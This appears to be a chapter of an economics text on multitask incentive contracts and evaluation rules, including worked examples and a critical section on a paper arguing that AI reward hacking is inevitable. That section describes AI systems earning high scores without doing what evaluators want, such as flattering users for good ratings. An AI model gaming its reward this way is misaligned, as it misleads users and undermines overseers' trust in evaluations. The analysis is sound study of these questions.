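$$B(t)-C(t)-\tfrac r2\,\alpha^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\alpha .$$

The fixed sum only divides this surplus between the principal and the agent, so the principal should choose the bonuses that maximize the surplus, given how the agent will respond.

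The agent works on each task until one more unit of effort would cost him as much as it earns. If he puts some effort into every task, the bonus $\alpha_i$ on task $i$ equals the marginal cost of effort on that task, $C_i$. Let $\mathbf C$ be the matrix of second derivatives $C_{ij}$, where $C_{ij}$ is the amount by which an extra unit of effort on task $j$ raises the marginal cost of task $i$. A small change in the bonuses, $\Delta\alpha$, then changes his efforts by $\Delta t=\mathbf C^{-1}\Delta\alpha$.

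An extra unit of effort on task $i$ adds $B_i-C_i$ to the surplus, which equals $B_i-\alpha_i$. Larger bonuses also increase the cost of risk, at a rate of $r\Sigma\alpha$. At the best bonuses these two effects balance, so $\mathbf C^{-1}(B'-\alpha)=r\Sigma\alpha$, where $B'$ is the list of marginal benefits. Rearranging gives

$$\alpha=(I+r\,\mathbf C\,\Sigma)^{-1}B'.$$

If effort on one task never affects the cost of effort on another, and the errors in the measures are unrelated, the formula reduces to the single-task formula for each task, $\alpha_i=B_i/(1+rC_{ii}\sigma_i^2)$. The principal can then set each bonus separately. If the tasks compete for the agent's time or energy, she has to set the bonuses together.

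### When one task leaves no trace

Suppose that task 1 is teaching basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and task 2 is teaching pupils to think for themselves, which nothing measures. The second task can carry no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom treat its measure as infinitely noisy, and their formula becomes

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

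The numerator is the net benefit of an extra unit of effort on basic skills. That unit adds $B_1$ directly, but it also displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of the unmeasured teaching, each worth $B_2$.

Suppose, for example, that both marginal benefits, both own-cost terms ($C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$) and the risk term $r\sigma_1^2$ equal 1, and that the cross-cost term $C_{12}$ varies.

| Cross-cost term | Best bonus | Change in basic-skills effort per unit of bonus | Change in unmeasured effort per unit of bonus | Surplus gained by using the best bonus |
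|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | +5.26 | −4.74 | 0.02 |

In the last row the teacher responds very strongly to the bonus, but nearly all of the extra drilling replaces the other teaching. Even the best bonus then adds so little that a school might reasonably offer none, whereas in a single-task model such a strong response would be a reason to offer a large one. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the best bonus is larger, rising to 0.86 with a cross-cost term of −0.5.

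Risk explains only part of the fall. If the test had no noise, the best bonus would still fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 across the three rows. When the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would mean cutting teachers' pay for good test results. But teachers can usually lower their pupils' scores without any effort, so this penalty would achieve nothing useful, and the school does best to offer no bonus.

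Holmström and Milgrom's case for weak incentives assumes that teachers do some of the unmeasured teaching without extra pay. If teachers did none, a bonus on test scores would have no unmeasured teaching to displace, and the best bonus in every row would return to 0.5. The argument is therefore weak for someone who cares only about the grade, like the student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom.

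The most extreme case is an agent who cares only about his total hours. Holmström and Milgrom describe a builder renovating a house who is content to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. He does not mind how he divides those hours, so he is willing to follow the owner's wishes. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his care or attention to detail. If she offers any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays him more than an hour spent on care, so he stops taking care. If a careless renovation is worth nothing to her, she does best to offer no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

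Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a bonus for speed puts quality at less risk. They acknowledge another possible explanation: homeowners often change the design midway, and a deadline agreed at the start would then lapse.

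### Directing attention without a bonus

A principal who cannot reward a task can still make the alternatives less attractive. Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict private activities at work most strictly for employees whose performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission has a stronger reason to return to work after a personal phone call than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage does.

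The principal can also divide the work differently. In a model with two identical workers and many small tasks, Holmström and Milgrom find that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other should get the remaining tasks. A school could do something similar if it could teach basic skills and independent thinking in separate lessons. The basic-skills teacher could then earn a bonus for test results without neglecting anything else.

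Ownership matters for a similar reason. Holmström and Milgrom report that chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after paying royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss himself, so it is safer to give him a strong incentive to increase sales than to give one to a manager.

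This pattern fits several theories of the firm, but Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found more specific evidence by studying when electronics companies employ their own sales staff and when they use independent representatives. Difficulty in measuring an individual's sales best predicted an in-house sales force. Most of the variables favoured by the main rival theory, such as the need for specialised training, had no significant effect.

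### The angle between value and measure

The measures discussed so far each track a single task, but most real measures mix several. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) studies measures that are imperfectly correlated with the value the principal cares about. A bonus on such a measure misdirects some effort, so the best bonus is weaker than standard theory suggests, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) summarizes a measure with two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk. The distortion number is the cosine of an angle, and *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that its square is the share of the attainable surplus that the principal can still secure.

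To see why, let the value of the agent's efforts be $d\cdot t=d_1t_1+\dots+d_nt_n$, and let the measure be $y\cdot t$ plus noise. Effort costs $\tfrac12\,t\cdot t$, which means that the tasks do not interact. For now, ignore risk. If the principal pays $\alpha$ for each unit of the measure, the agent chooses $t=\alpha y$. The measure alone fixes the direction of his effort, and the bonus only determines how much of it there is. The surplus is

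$$\alpha\,(d\cdot y)-\tfrac12\alpha^2\,(y\cdot y),$$

which is largest at $\alpha=(d\cdot y)/(y\cdot y)$, where it equals $\tfrac12(d\cdot y)^2/(y\cdot y)$. If the principal could dictate effort, she would choose $t=d$ and the surplus would be $\tfrac12\,d\cdot d$. Dividing the first surplus by the second gives

$$\frac{(d\cdot y)^2}{(d\cdot d)(y\cdot y)}=\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of value and the direction of the measure.

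Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, so $d=(1,1)$ and the attainable surplus is 1. A measure that captures only the first task, $y=(1,0)$, lies at 45 degrees to $d$. The best bonus is 1, and the agent puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second. The surplus is $\tfrac12$, half of what is attainable. With the measure $(3,1)$, the best bonus is 0.4 and the efforts are 1.2 and 0.4. They are worth 1.6 and cost 0.8, so the surplus is 0.8 and only a fifth of what is attainable is lost. Multiplying a measure by a constant doesn't change the efforts or the surplus, since the principal can adjust the bonus to match.

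The geometry is the same when the agent can game the measure. Suppose the first action is studying and the second is cheating, so the value is $(1,0)$ and the test score is $(1,1)$. The angle is again 45 degrees, and half of the surplus is lost. The evaluator's best bonus is now one half, because raising the bonus increases cheating as much as studying.

Noise multiplies the remaining surplus by $1/(1+r\sigma^2/(y\cdot y))$, so a principal may prefer a distorted measure to an undistorted but noisy one. For two equally valuable tasks, the measure $(1,1)$ has no distortion, but it preserves only two thirds of the surplus if $r\sigma^2=1$. The distorted measure $(3,1)$ preserves four fifths if it has no noise.

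The simple cosine rule fails when the tasks interact. In one of Budde's examples, only the first of two actions has value, the measure counts both equally, and doing more of either action makes the other easier. The cosine rule predicts that half of the surplus will remain, but the true share is three quarters. Reversing the sign of the interaction, so that each action makes the other harder, reduces the share to one quarter. Budde restores the rule by redefining the tasks as combinations that do not interact, but some of these combinations contain negative amounts of an original task, which makes them hard to interpret.

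### Adding measures

A second measure can correct the direction of the first. In *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994), Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie worked out how to combine several measures. Without risk, the best weights bring the direction of the combined measure as close as possible to that of value. The calculation is the same as a least-squares regression of value on the measures.

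If the first measure is $(3,1)$ and the second is $(0,1)$, weights of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ produce exactly $(1,1)$, and the principal recovers the lost fifth. A second measure of $(1,0)$ also works, but only with weights of 1 and −2. The principal then penalises a measure of useful work because the first measure gives that work too much weight. Kleinberg and Raghavan's linear rules do not allow negative weights, so their evaluator could not make this correction.

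The principal can sometimes achieve the full surplus with fewer measures than tasks. With three equally valuable tasks, the measures $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ lose nothing because they add up to $(1,1,1)$. The measures $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ lose a third of the surplus because neither depends on the third task. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) gives a condition for achieving the full surplus. A set of measures is *balanced* if no change in behaviour can move one measure while leaving both the other measures and the true value unchanged. If a set is balanced and none of its measures duplicates information in the others, some linear contract with a risk-neutral agent achieves the full surplus.

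In a set of measures that meets Budde's condition, every measure has a nonzero weight, so removing any one of them brings the distortion back. Companies often rely on customer surveys and similar evidence that a court could not verify, so they cannot write some of the measures into a formal contract. Each added measure also brings its own noise into pay, which risk-averse agents dislike.

### Weighting the items of an AI benchmark

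Companies that develop AI models compete on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions, or items. A benchmark's score is usually the plain average over its items. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use the multitask model to study how much each item should count. A benchmark designer announces a list of weights $v$, and a company, called the lab, decides how much to spend on different kinds of training. The lab dislikes risk because an expensive training run may not raise the score.

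Let $w$ list the social value of better performance on each item. A matrix $M$ records how improvable the items are: its entry $M_{jk}$ is the rise in the expected score on item $j$ when the designer adds one unit of weight to item $k$. The weights that maximise social value, after subtracting training costs and the lab's cost of risk, are

$$v^*=(M+r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw.$$

With a single item of social value $w$, improvability $m$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best weight is $wm/(m+r\sigma^2)$. If $r\sigma^2=1$, this weight is half the item's social value when $m=1$ and four fifths of it when $m=4$.

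This model leaves out the problem of the neglected task because it assumes that society values only performance on the benchmark's items. If the lab did not mind risk, or if scores had no noise, the designer could achieve the best possible result by setting $v=w$, however hard the items are to improve. An item's improvability should therefore affect its weight only when scores are noisy and the lab minds risk.

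Haupt and colleagues then estimate value, improvability and noise separately for items in OLMES, a collection that includes multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. For value, they use a survey of 1,500 workers, who rated how much they wanted AI to take over tasks in their jobs and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model judged which work activities each item drew on. On the automation measure, only 6% of the weight in these judgements fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper. When both kinds of preference counted, each of the 52 mathematics items in a sample of 317 items ranked below at least one general-knowledge item.

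To estimate improvability, Haupt and colleagues compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve about half of the items. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, was cheapest for about a third. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was cheapest for 14%, and the median cost of improving these items was 29 times the median for items best improved by fine-tuning. They suggest that equal weights would steer labs towards the items that fine-tuning improves cheaply. But differences in cost do not show distortion by themselves, because improving cheap items first is efficient if they are as valuable as the others.

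The noise estimates come from eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting conditions. Items from HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge tended to be noisier than items from the other tests. After an adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag items were still about three times as noisy as MMLU items.

Haupt and colleagues do not calculate $v^*$, which would require choosing a value for the lab's risk aversion. They also warn that the models they studied are far smaller than the leading ones and that the resulting bias could go in either direction. Workers' preferences leave out the interests of students and scientists, as well as long-run innovation. This matters most for the result on mathematics, since the value of better mathematical reasoning may lie largely outside the tasks in the survey. The audit is a reasonable way to find items that deserve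 closer scrutiny, but it does not yet provide weights that a benchmark could adopt.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

*Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system earns a high score from its evaluators without doing what they wanted. For example, a chatbot might flatter users because flattery earns good ratings. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that evaluating a complex task with a limited set of measures makes reward hacking unavoidable. They derive their main theorem from four axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny. The axioms are that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has finite resources.

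In their model, the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns on each. Dimension $i$ has true value $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards only the first $K$ dimensions, with weights $\rho_i$. The agent behaves as if dimension $i$ were worth

$$\lambda\rho_i+(1-\lambda)w_i\ \text{ if it is scored},\qquad (1-\lambda)w_i\ \text{ if it is not}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent pursues the score rather than the designers' true objective. The agent always gives the unscored dimensions the lowest weight relative to their true value, so it puts less effort into them than the designers would like.

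Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is scored, and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $\rho_1=w_1=w_2=1$, the agent's weights are 1 and $\tfrac12$. Effort is proportional to the squares of these weights, so the scored dimension gets 80% and the other gets 20%. The designers would prefer an equal split, and they lose about 5% of the value it would have produced.

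The theorem holds in this model, but it does not follow from the four axioms. An evaluator could report a single number equal to the true total quality, $q_1+q_2$. This evaluation has one dimension and quality has two, so it satisfies the second axiom, which does not restrict how the evaluation compresses quality. An agent that maximises this number divides its effort exactly as the designers want. The proof relies on the stronger assumption that some valuable dimensions do not affect the score. As with Baker's angle, the agent's division of effort depends on the direction of the measure, not the number of measures.

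Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that a single overall score could cover everything. They reply that one number gives the agent feedback in only one direction and leaves all other directions uncontrolled. But if the score equals the true value, changes in those other directions do not affect the value either. Designers do not need to measure each dimension separately to motivate effort on it. In practice, nobody knows how to build a score that tracks true value closely across everything an AI system might do. That is a good reason to expect reward hacking in many systems, but it depends on the errors of real evaluators and does not follow from finiteness alone.

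Inevitable distortion can also be very small. If we reduce the reward weight in the example from 1 to 0.1, the split becomes 55% to 45% and the loss falls to about 0.1%. This is Holmström and Milgrom's argument for weak incentives again. It works especially well here because we assume the agent spends its whole budget however small the reward. That assumption would be hard to defend for a system that learns its skills from those rewards.

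Wang and Huang also propose a *distortion index*, which is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by that dimension's true value. Designers can often estimate the index before they release a system by calculating how strongly the *reward model*, a program that scores outputs during training, responds to each dimension. For instance, if human raters cannot tell uncomfortable truths from pleasant errors, the reward model will overvalue pleasing the user, and designers can predict flattery from the high index on that dimension.

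The index is useful for comparing dimensions that are equally valuable and equally easy to improve. Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that a scored dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index exceeds 1. The example with the weaker reward contradicts this. The scored dimension has an index of 0.55 but gets 55% of the effort instead of 50%, because the other dimension's index is even lower.

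Their second main result concerns AI agents that use tools such as web browsers and databases. Under a fifth axiom, each tool adds one dimension of quality, and a fixed share of the pairs of tools add one each, because the agent may combine two tools badly. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero.

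Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes ever more severe as coverage falls. They rely on their first theorem for this step, but that theorem does not show that lower coverage always means greater distortion. Extending the square-root example to many equally valuable dimensions, with a reward weight of 1 on each scored one, gives these losses:

| Share of dimensions scored | Value lost if $\lambda=0.5$ | Value lost if $\lambda=0.9$ |
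|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5% | 23% |
| 1/10 | 3.5% | 42% |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 23% |

When $\lambda$ is 0.5, a scored dimension receives only four times as much effort as an unscored one. If few dimensions are scored, they receive little of the budget, and the agent divides the rest in the right proportions. When $\lambda$ is 0.9, the ratio is a hundred to one, and a few scored dimensions can take most of the effort. Adding tools is therefore much more dangerous when the agent cares about little except its score. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring the unscored dimensions of quality, but they have not yet run the experiment.

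## When can an evaluation rule produce a chosen effort profile?

In Baker's model, a test that rewards studying and cheating equally always produces some of each, because each activity gets more tiring as the agent does more of it. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask whether an evaluator can eliminate the cheating. Their student has a fixed amount of effort, and an hour of any activity uses the same amount of it, so a slight advantage for studying can attract all of the student's effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan show exactly when an evaluator can create that advantage.

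### From effort to score

The agent divides a budget $B$ of effort among $m$ actions and puts $x_j\ge 0$ into action $j$, so the efforts add up to at most $B$. Each unit of effort on action $j$ adds $\alpha_{ji}\ge 0$ to the input of feature $i$. A conversion function $f_i$ then turns the total input into the value of the feature:

$$F_i=f_i\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_{ji}x_j\Big).$$

Each $f_i$ is smooth, strictly increasing and weakly concave, so each extra unit of input raises $f_i$, but never by more than the previous unit did. For example, a test score might rise quickly with the first hours of work and slowly with the last.

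The evaluator announces a rule $M$, and the agent chooses the efforts that maximize $M(F)$. For a rule to count as monotone, Kleinberg and Raghavan also require that there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise the score. If every feature responds to some action, the agent can therefore always raise its score with more effort, so it spends its whole budget. A linear rule has the form $\beta_1F_1+\dots+\beta_nF_n$, where at least one weight must be positive. Doubling all the weights does not change the agent's choice, so only their proportions matter.

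The results also apply to an agent who has no fixed effort budget but loses a constant amount of utility for each unit of effort. Such an agent behaves exactly like one with some fixed budget.

### Studying against cheating and copying

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical example, a unit of studying adds 2 to the inputs of both the test score and the homework score. A unit of cheating adds 3 to the test input alone, and a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework input alone. Studying therefore raises either score by less per unit of effort than cheating or copying does.

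Suppose for now that each score equals its input, and let the test have weight $w$ and the homework $1-w$. A unit of studying adds $2w+2(1-w)=2$ to the grade, whatever the weight. A unit of cheating adds $3w$, and a unit of copying adds $3(1-w)$. Studying is best when neither $3w$ nor $3(1-w)$ exceeds 2, so $w$ must be between one third and two thirds. The student copies if the test counts for less than a third of the grade and cheats if it counts for more than two thirds.

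Studying can be a student's best choice because it raises both scores at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the similar example of a website that ranks restaurants by the quality of their reviews and their number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for false reviews or false visits, but better food improves both measures.

If cheating and copying add 5 instead of 3, no weight works. Cheating is unattractive only if $5w\le 2$, so the test can count for at most 40%. Copying is unattractive only if $5(1-w)\le 2$, so the test must count for at least 60%. No other monotone rule works either. A student who spends half of each unit of effort on cheating and half on copying gains 2.5 on both scores, against 2 from studying, and any monotone rule gives higher scores at least as good a grade. The student could also match the scores from studying with less effort and use the rest to raise the grade further.

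| Gain from a unit of cheating or copying | Cheating and copying needed to match a unit of studying | Test weights that make studying best |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.60 units | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.33 units | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 unit | 0.50 only |
| 5 | 0.80 units | none |

The teacher does not need to make every kind of gaming harder. Suppose cheating and copying each add 5 per unit, until invigilators reduce the gain from cheating to 2.5. Matching a unit of studying now takes 0.8 units of cheating and 0.4 of copying, or 1.2 in all. Studying becomes the best choice when the test counts for between 60% and 80% of the grade, even though copying is as easy as before. The invigilators let the teacher give the test more weight without making cheating the best choice, and the homework then has too little weight for copying to be better than studying.

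### The cheapest substitute

The middle column of the table points to a general test. The *substitutability* of action $j$ is the least total effort, in any actions, that matches or exceeds the inputs from one unit of action $j$:

$$\kappa_j=\min\ \sum_{k=1}^m y_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k=1}^m\alpha_{ki}y_k\ge\alpha_{ji}\ \text{ for every feature } i,\qquad y_k\ge 0.$$

This is the cook's problem again, except that every portion of food takes one unit of effort and the basket must match the nutrients in one portion of food $j$. The cook can always choose that portion, so $\kappa_j$ is at most 1. In the classroom, studying has a substitutability of 1 in the first three rows of the table and 0.8 in the last.

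Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a monotone rule can lead the agent to spend the whole budget on action $j$ exactly when $\kappa_j=1$, and that a linear rule is enough in that case.

Suppose first that $\kappa_j<1$, and let $y$ be the substitute that requires the least effort. If the agent spends effort $x_j>0$ on action $j$, it can withdraw that effort and add $y_kx_j$ to each action $k$ instead. No feature's input falls, so under a monotone rule the score does not fall either. The change frees $(1-\kappa_j)x_j$ of effort, which the agent can use to raise the score, so the original profile was not a best response. Therefore, when $\kappa_j<1$, the agent puts no effort into action $j$ under any monotone rule.

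Now suppose that $\kappa_j=1$. The dual program sets a price $p_i\ge0$ on each feature's input:

$$\max\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i\alpha_{ji}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\alpha_{ki}\le1\ \text{ for every action } k.$$

Its value is also 1, so there are prices at which a unit of action $j$ produces inputs worth exactly 1 and a unit of any other action produces inputs worth at most 1. If every feature equals its input, the evaluator can use these prices as the weights of the rule. In the classroom with gains of 3, a price of $\tfrac14$ on each input, which corresponds to a grade that counts the test and the homework equally, makes a unit of studying worth 1 and a unit of cheating or copying worth $\tfrac34$.

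If the conversion functions are curved, the evaluator has to correct for diminishing returns. Let $s_i$ be the input of feature $i$ when the agent spends the whole budget on action $j$. The slope $f_i'(s_i)$ is the amount that a little extra input adds to the feature at that point, and the evaluator sets

$$\beta_i=\frac{p_i}{f_i'(s_i)}.$$

A small increase in the input to feature $i$ then raises the score at the rate $p_i$. At the target profile $x^*$, action $j$ therefore has a marginal return of 1, and no action has a higher return.

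It remains to rule out large changes of effort. Write $H(x)$ for the score from profile $x$ and $g_k$ for the marginal return to action $k$ at the target. The score is concave in effort, so it never rises above the straight-line forecast from these marginal returns. For any profile within the budget,

$$H(x)\ \le\ H(x^*)+\sum_k g_k(x_k-x^*_k)\ \le\ H(x^*)+\sum_k x_k-B\ \le\ H(x^*).$$

The middle step holds because no $g_k$ exceeds 1 and the target spends all of $B$ on an action whose return is 1. No profile does better than the target, so the target is a best response.

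### Several actions at once

An evaluator may be able to produce each of two actions alone but not a mixture of them. In the classroom with gains of 3, the teacher could get students to spend all their effort on cheating by grading only the test, or on copying by grading only the homework. But no monotone rule leads a student to do both. Half a unit of each adds 1.5 to both inputs, as does three quarters of a unit of studying. A student who both cheated and copied could therefore replace equal amounts of the two with studying and have effort left over.

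Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore define substitutability for a set $S$ of actions. The agent may choose which mixture $z$ of the actions in $S$ to replace, as long as it contains at least one unit of effort in total:

$$\kappa_S=\min\ \sum_k y_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\alpha_{ki}y_k\ge\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_{ji}z_j\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{j\in S}z_j\ge1,\qquad y,z\ge0.$$

For cheating and copying together, $\kappa_S$ is 0.75, although each has a substitutability of 1 by itself.

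If $\kappa_S<1$, no monotone rule can lead the agent to use all the actions in $S$. Any profile that puts positive effort into each of them contains $cz$ for some small $c>0$. The agent can replace $cz$ with $cy$, which lowers no feature and leaves spare effort to raise the score.

Suppose instead that $\kappa_S=1$ and that the evaluator wants a particular profile $x^*$ that spends the whole budget on the actions in $S$. Consider one unit of effort divided in the same proportions as $x^*$. No allocation of less than one unit matches this mixture, so the dual program again provides prices at which the mixture is worth 1 and no single action is worth more than 1. The mixture's value is a weighted average of the values of its actions, so it can equal 1 only if every action in the target profile is worth exactly 1. The evaluator divides the prices by the slopes at $x^*$, as before, and the concavity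 argument shows that $x^*$ is a best response.

These arguments establish the paper's main result, Theorem 3. For any profile $x^*$ that spends the whole budget, the following statements are equivalent:

- Some linear rule makes $x^*$ a best response.
- Some monotone rule makes $x^*$ a best response.
- For every way of dividing the whole budget among the actions used in $x^*$, or among only some of them, there is a linear rule that makes that division a best response.

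An efficient algorithm decides whether $x^*$ is incentivizable and finds suitable weights if it is. It only has to solve linear programs.

The last statement means that feasibility depends on which actions the profile contains, not on how much effort goes into each. A teacher who can get students to spend 90% of their effort on studying and 10% on cheating could also get them to do the reverse. If a profile that includes a bad action is infeasible, an evaluator can't make it feasible by allowing only a little of that action.

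### The weights still depend on the budget

The teacher can tell from the table of inputs alone whether studying is achievable, because the definition of substitutability does not include the budget or the conversion functions. But to choose the right weights, she has to know how much effort the students have and how quickly returns diminish.

Suppose the gains are again 2 and 3 and the homework score still equals its input, but the test score is now $\ln(1+s)$, where $s$ is the test's input. A student with one unit of effort who only studies reaches a test input of 2, where the slope is one third. The teacher has to raise the test's weight to make up for this shallow slope, and studying is best when the test counts for between 60% and 86% of the grade. A student with ten units who only studies reaches an input of 20, where the slope is $\tfrac1{21}$, so the test has to count for between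 91% and 98%.

If the teacher gives the test 70% of the weight, the student with one unit studies the whole time. The student with ten units studies for 1.83 units and spends the remaining 8.17 copying homework, because more study would barely raise the test score. If the teacher raises the test's weight to 95% to correct this, the student with one unit spends it all on cheating.

No linear rule gets both students to devote themselves to studying, but a nonlinear one does. The teacher can convert the test score back into its input, $e^{F_T}-1$, and average this with the homework score. Each unit of studying then adds 2 to the grade and each unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5, however much effort the student has. This does not contradict Theorem 3, which concerns a single agent whose budget the evaluator knows. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing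 Objectives* (2026) recounts a more general result that nonlinear rules can do more than linear ones when several agents convert effort differently.

### When the student is indifferent

Kleinberg and Raghavan count a profile as incentivizable if it is one of the agent's best responses, even if there are others. In the classroom with gains of 3, a test weight of exactly two thirds makes studying and cheating equally rewarding. The teacher can break this tie by choosing a weight of one half.

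She cannot do that when cheating and copying add 4. The only weight that works is one half, which makes all three actions add 2 to the grade. Studying has a substitutability of 1, so it meets the condition, but a student who divides the time equally between cheating and copying gets the same scores as one who studies, so no rule based on those scores can treat them differently.

Economists usually assume that the agent settles ties in the principal's favour. Dütting and colleagues explain that a small change to the contract would make the agent strictly prefer the action the principal wants. An employer can give the worker a slightly larger share of her profit, so that the worker prefers whichever of the tied actions is more profitable for her. A teacher has no equivalent, because she cares about learning, and the tied students' scores do not show any difference in learning.

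To find out whether she can make studying strictly best, the teacher can repeat the substitutability calculation with studying removed from the list of possible substitutes. The result, shown in the middle column of the table, can now exceed 1. If it does, some linear rule makes studying the only best response. With gains of 3 the result is $\tfrac43$, and at equal weights a unit of studying is worth $\tfrac43$ as much as a unit of cheating or copying. No other weights give studying a larger advantage over the next-best activity. This number is more useful in practice than $\kappa_j$ because it also measures the teacher's margin for error. If it is only just above 1, a small misjudgement of how easy it is to cheat could make her chosen formula fail.

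Mixtures of actions are harder to guarantee. When features equal their inputs, a rule that makes a mixture a best response must make all of its actions equally rewarding, so any other division of effort among them is just as good for the agent. A teacher who wanted exactly half studying and half cheating could not make the student prefer that split to the others. Diminishing returns can remove this problem, as they do for the student who stops studying after exactly 1.83 units.

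### Tiredness and pass marks

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) notes that Kleinberg and Raghavan's agent is special in two ways. Its effort has a linear cost, and it always tries to raise its score, whereas many real applicants only need to pass.

Studying can drive out everything else only because the cost of effort is linear. Suppose instead that each activity becomes more tiring the more the student does it, so that the budget limits the sum of the squared efforts. If features equal their inputs, the student does best by dividing effort in proportion to what each action adds to the grade. With gains of 2 and 3 and equal weights, the ratio of cheating to studying to copying is 1.5 to 2 to 1.5, so only 40% of the effort goes into studying. No choice of weights eliminates both cheating and copying. As in Baker's model, the teacher can reduce the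 distortion but not remove it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's test is therefore most informative about people who have a fixed amount of time and do not much mind how they spend it.

A pass-fail rule is not monotone as Kleinberg and Raghavan define the term, because better scores have no further effect once a student has passed. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules suit an evaluator who can only accept or reject.

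In the classroom with gains of 3 from cheating and copying and a budget of one unit, the teacher could require a score of 2 on both the test and the homework. Only a student who studies the whole time can pass. If she requires only 1.5 on each, a student can pass by cheating for half the time and copying for the other half. Passing has to take the student's entire budget, so the teacher needs to know that budget precisely. With gains of 5, a student could score 2 on both by studying the whole time, or by spending 0.4 units each on cheating and copying. A student who doesn't value the 0.2 units left over might still study, but one who would rather have the time off would cheat and copy.

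### The price of ruling out penalties

In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, a short version of the paper, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2020) summarise their theorem by saying that a linear mechanism suffices whenever any "reasonable" mechanism works. By "reasonable" they mean monotone, which excludes some rules that evaluators use every day.

Suppose a teacher sees two features of an essay, its quality $F_1$ and its overlap with published texts $F_2$. An hour of original writing adds 1 to quality and nothing to overlap. An hour of copying adds 2 to quality and 1 to overlap. Half an hour of copying therefore produces as much quality as an hour of writing, plus some overlap, so writing has a substitutability of one half. No monotone rule can lead the student to write. But the rule $F_1-2F_2$ gives the student 1 for an hour of writing and $2-2=0$ for an hour of copying,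 so the student writes.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider only monotone rules because all the features in their model rise with effort, including the effort the evaluator wants. This is a good reason not to penalise test scores, which rise with studying, but a weaker one when, as here, a feature responds only to unwanted effort. The teacher cannot avoid the restriction by measuring originality instead of overlap, because copying would lower originality and the model does not allow effort to lower a feature.

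Still, penalising a feature often gives the agent a reason to hide it, which a monotone rule never does. If the student can remove all the overlap from an hour's copying with six minutes of rewording, disguised copying adds about 1.8 to quality per hour and nothing to overlap. The penalty then has no effect on disguised copying, and no weights on quality and overlap lead the student to write.

A penalty can also discourage behaviour that nobody wants to discourage. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child welfare system that uses a family's history with public services to assess risk. If receiving food stamps or public housing raises a family's risk score, parents who need help may avoid asking for it.

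Diminishing returns make penalties harder to design. Suppose that overlap is $1-e^{-s}$ after $s$ hours of copying, so the first copied passages raise it much faster than later ones. Under the rule $F_1-2F_2$, a student who spends two hours on original writing scores 2 and would score less by replacing a little of that writing with copying. But copying for the full two hours scores about 2.27. The negative weight makes the score no longer concave in effort, so an evaluator who checks only small changes can miss a large change that raises the score. A weight of $-3$ on overlap would be enough to make writing the best choice again.

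### Why a weighted sum is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that their proof strategy resembles Hermalin and Katz's. Both proofs use linear programming duality to show that a suitable rule exists whenever the desired behaviour has no easier substitute. Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, calls this the surprising part of Hermalin and Katz's theorem. An easier substitute clearly prevents any rule from working, but it is less obvious that nothing else can.

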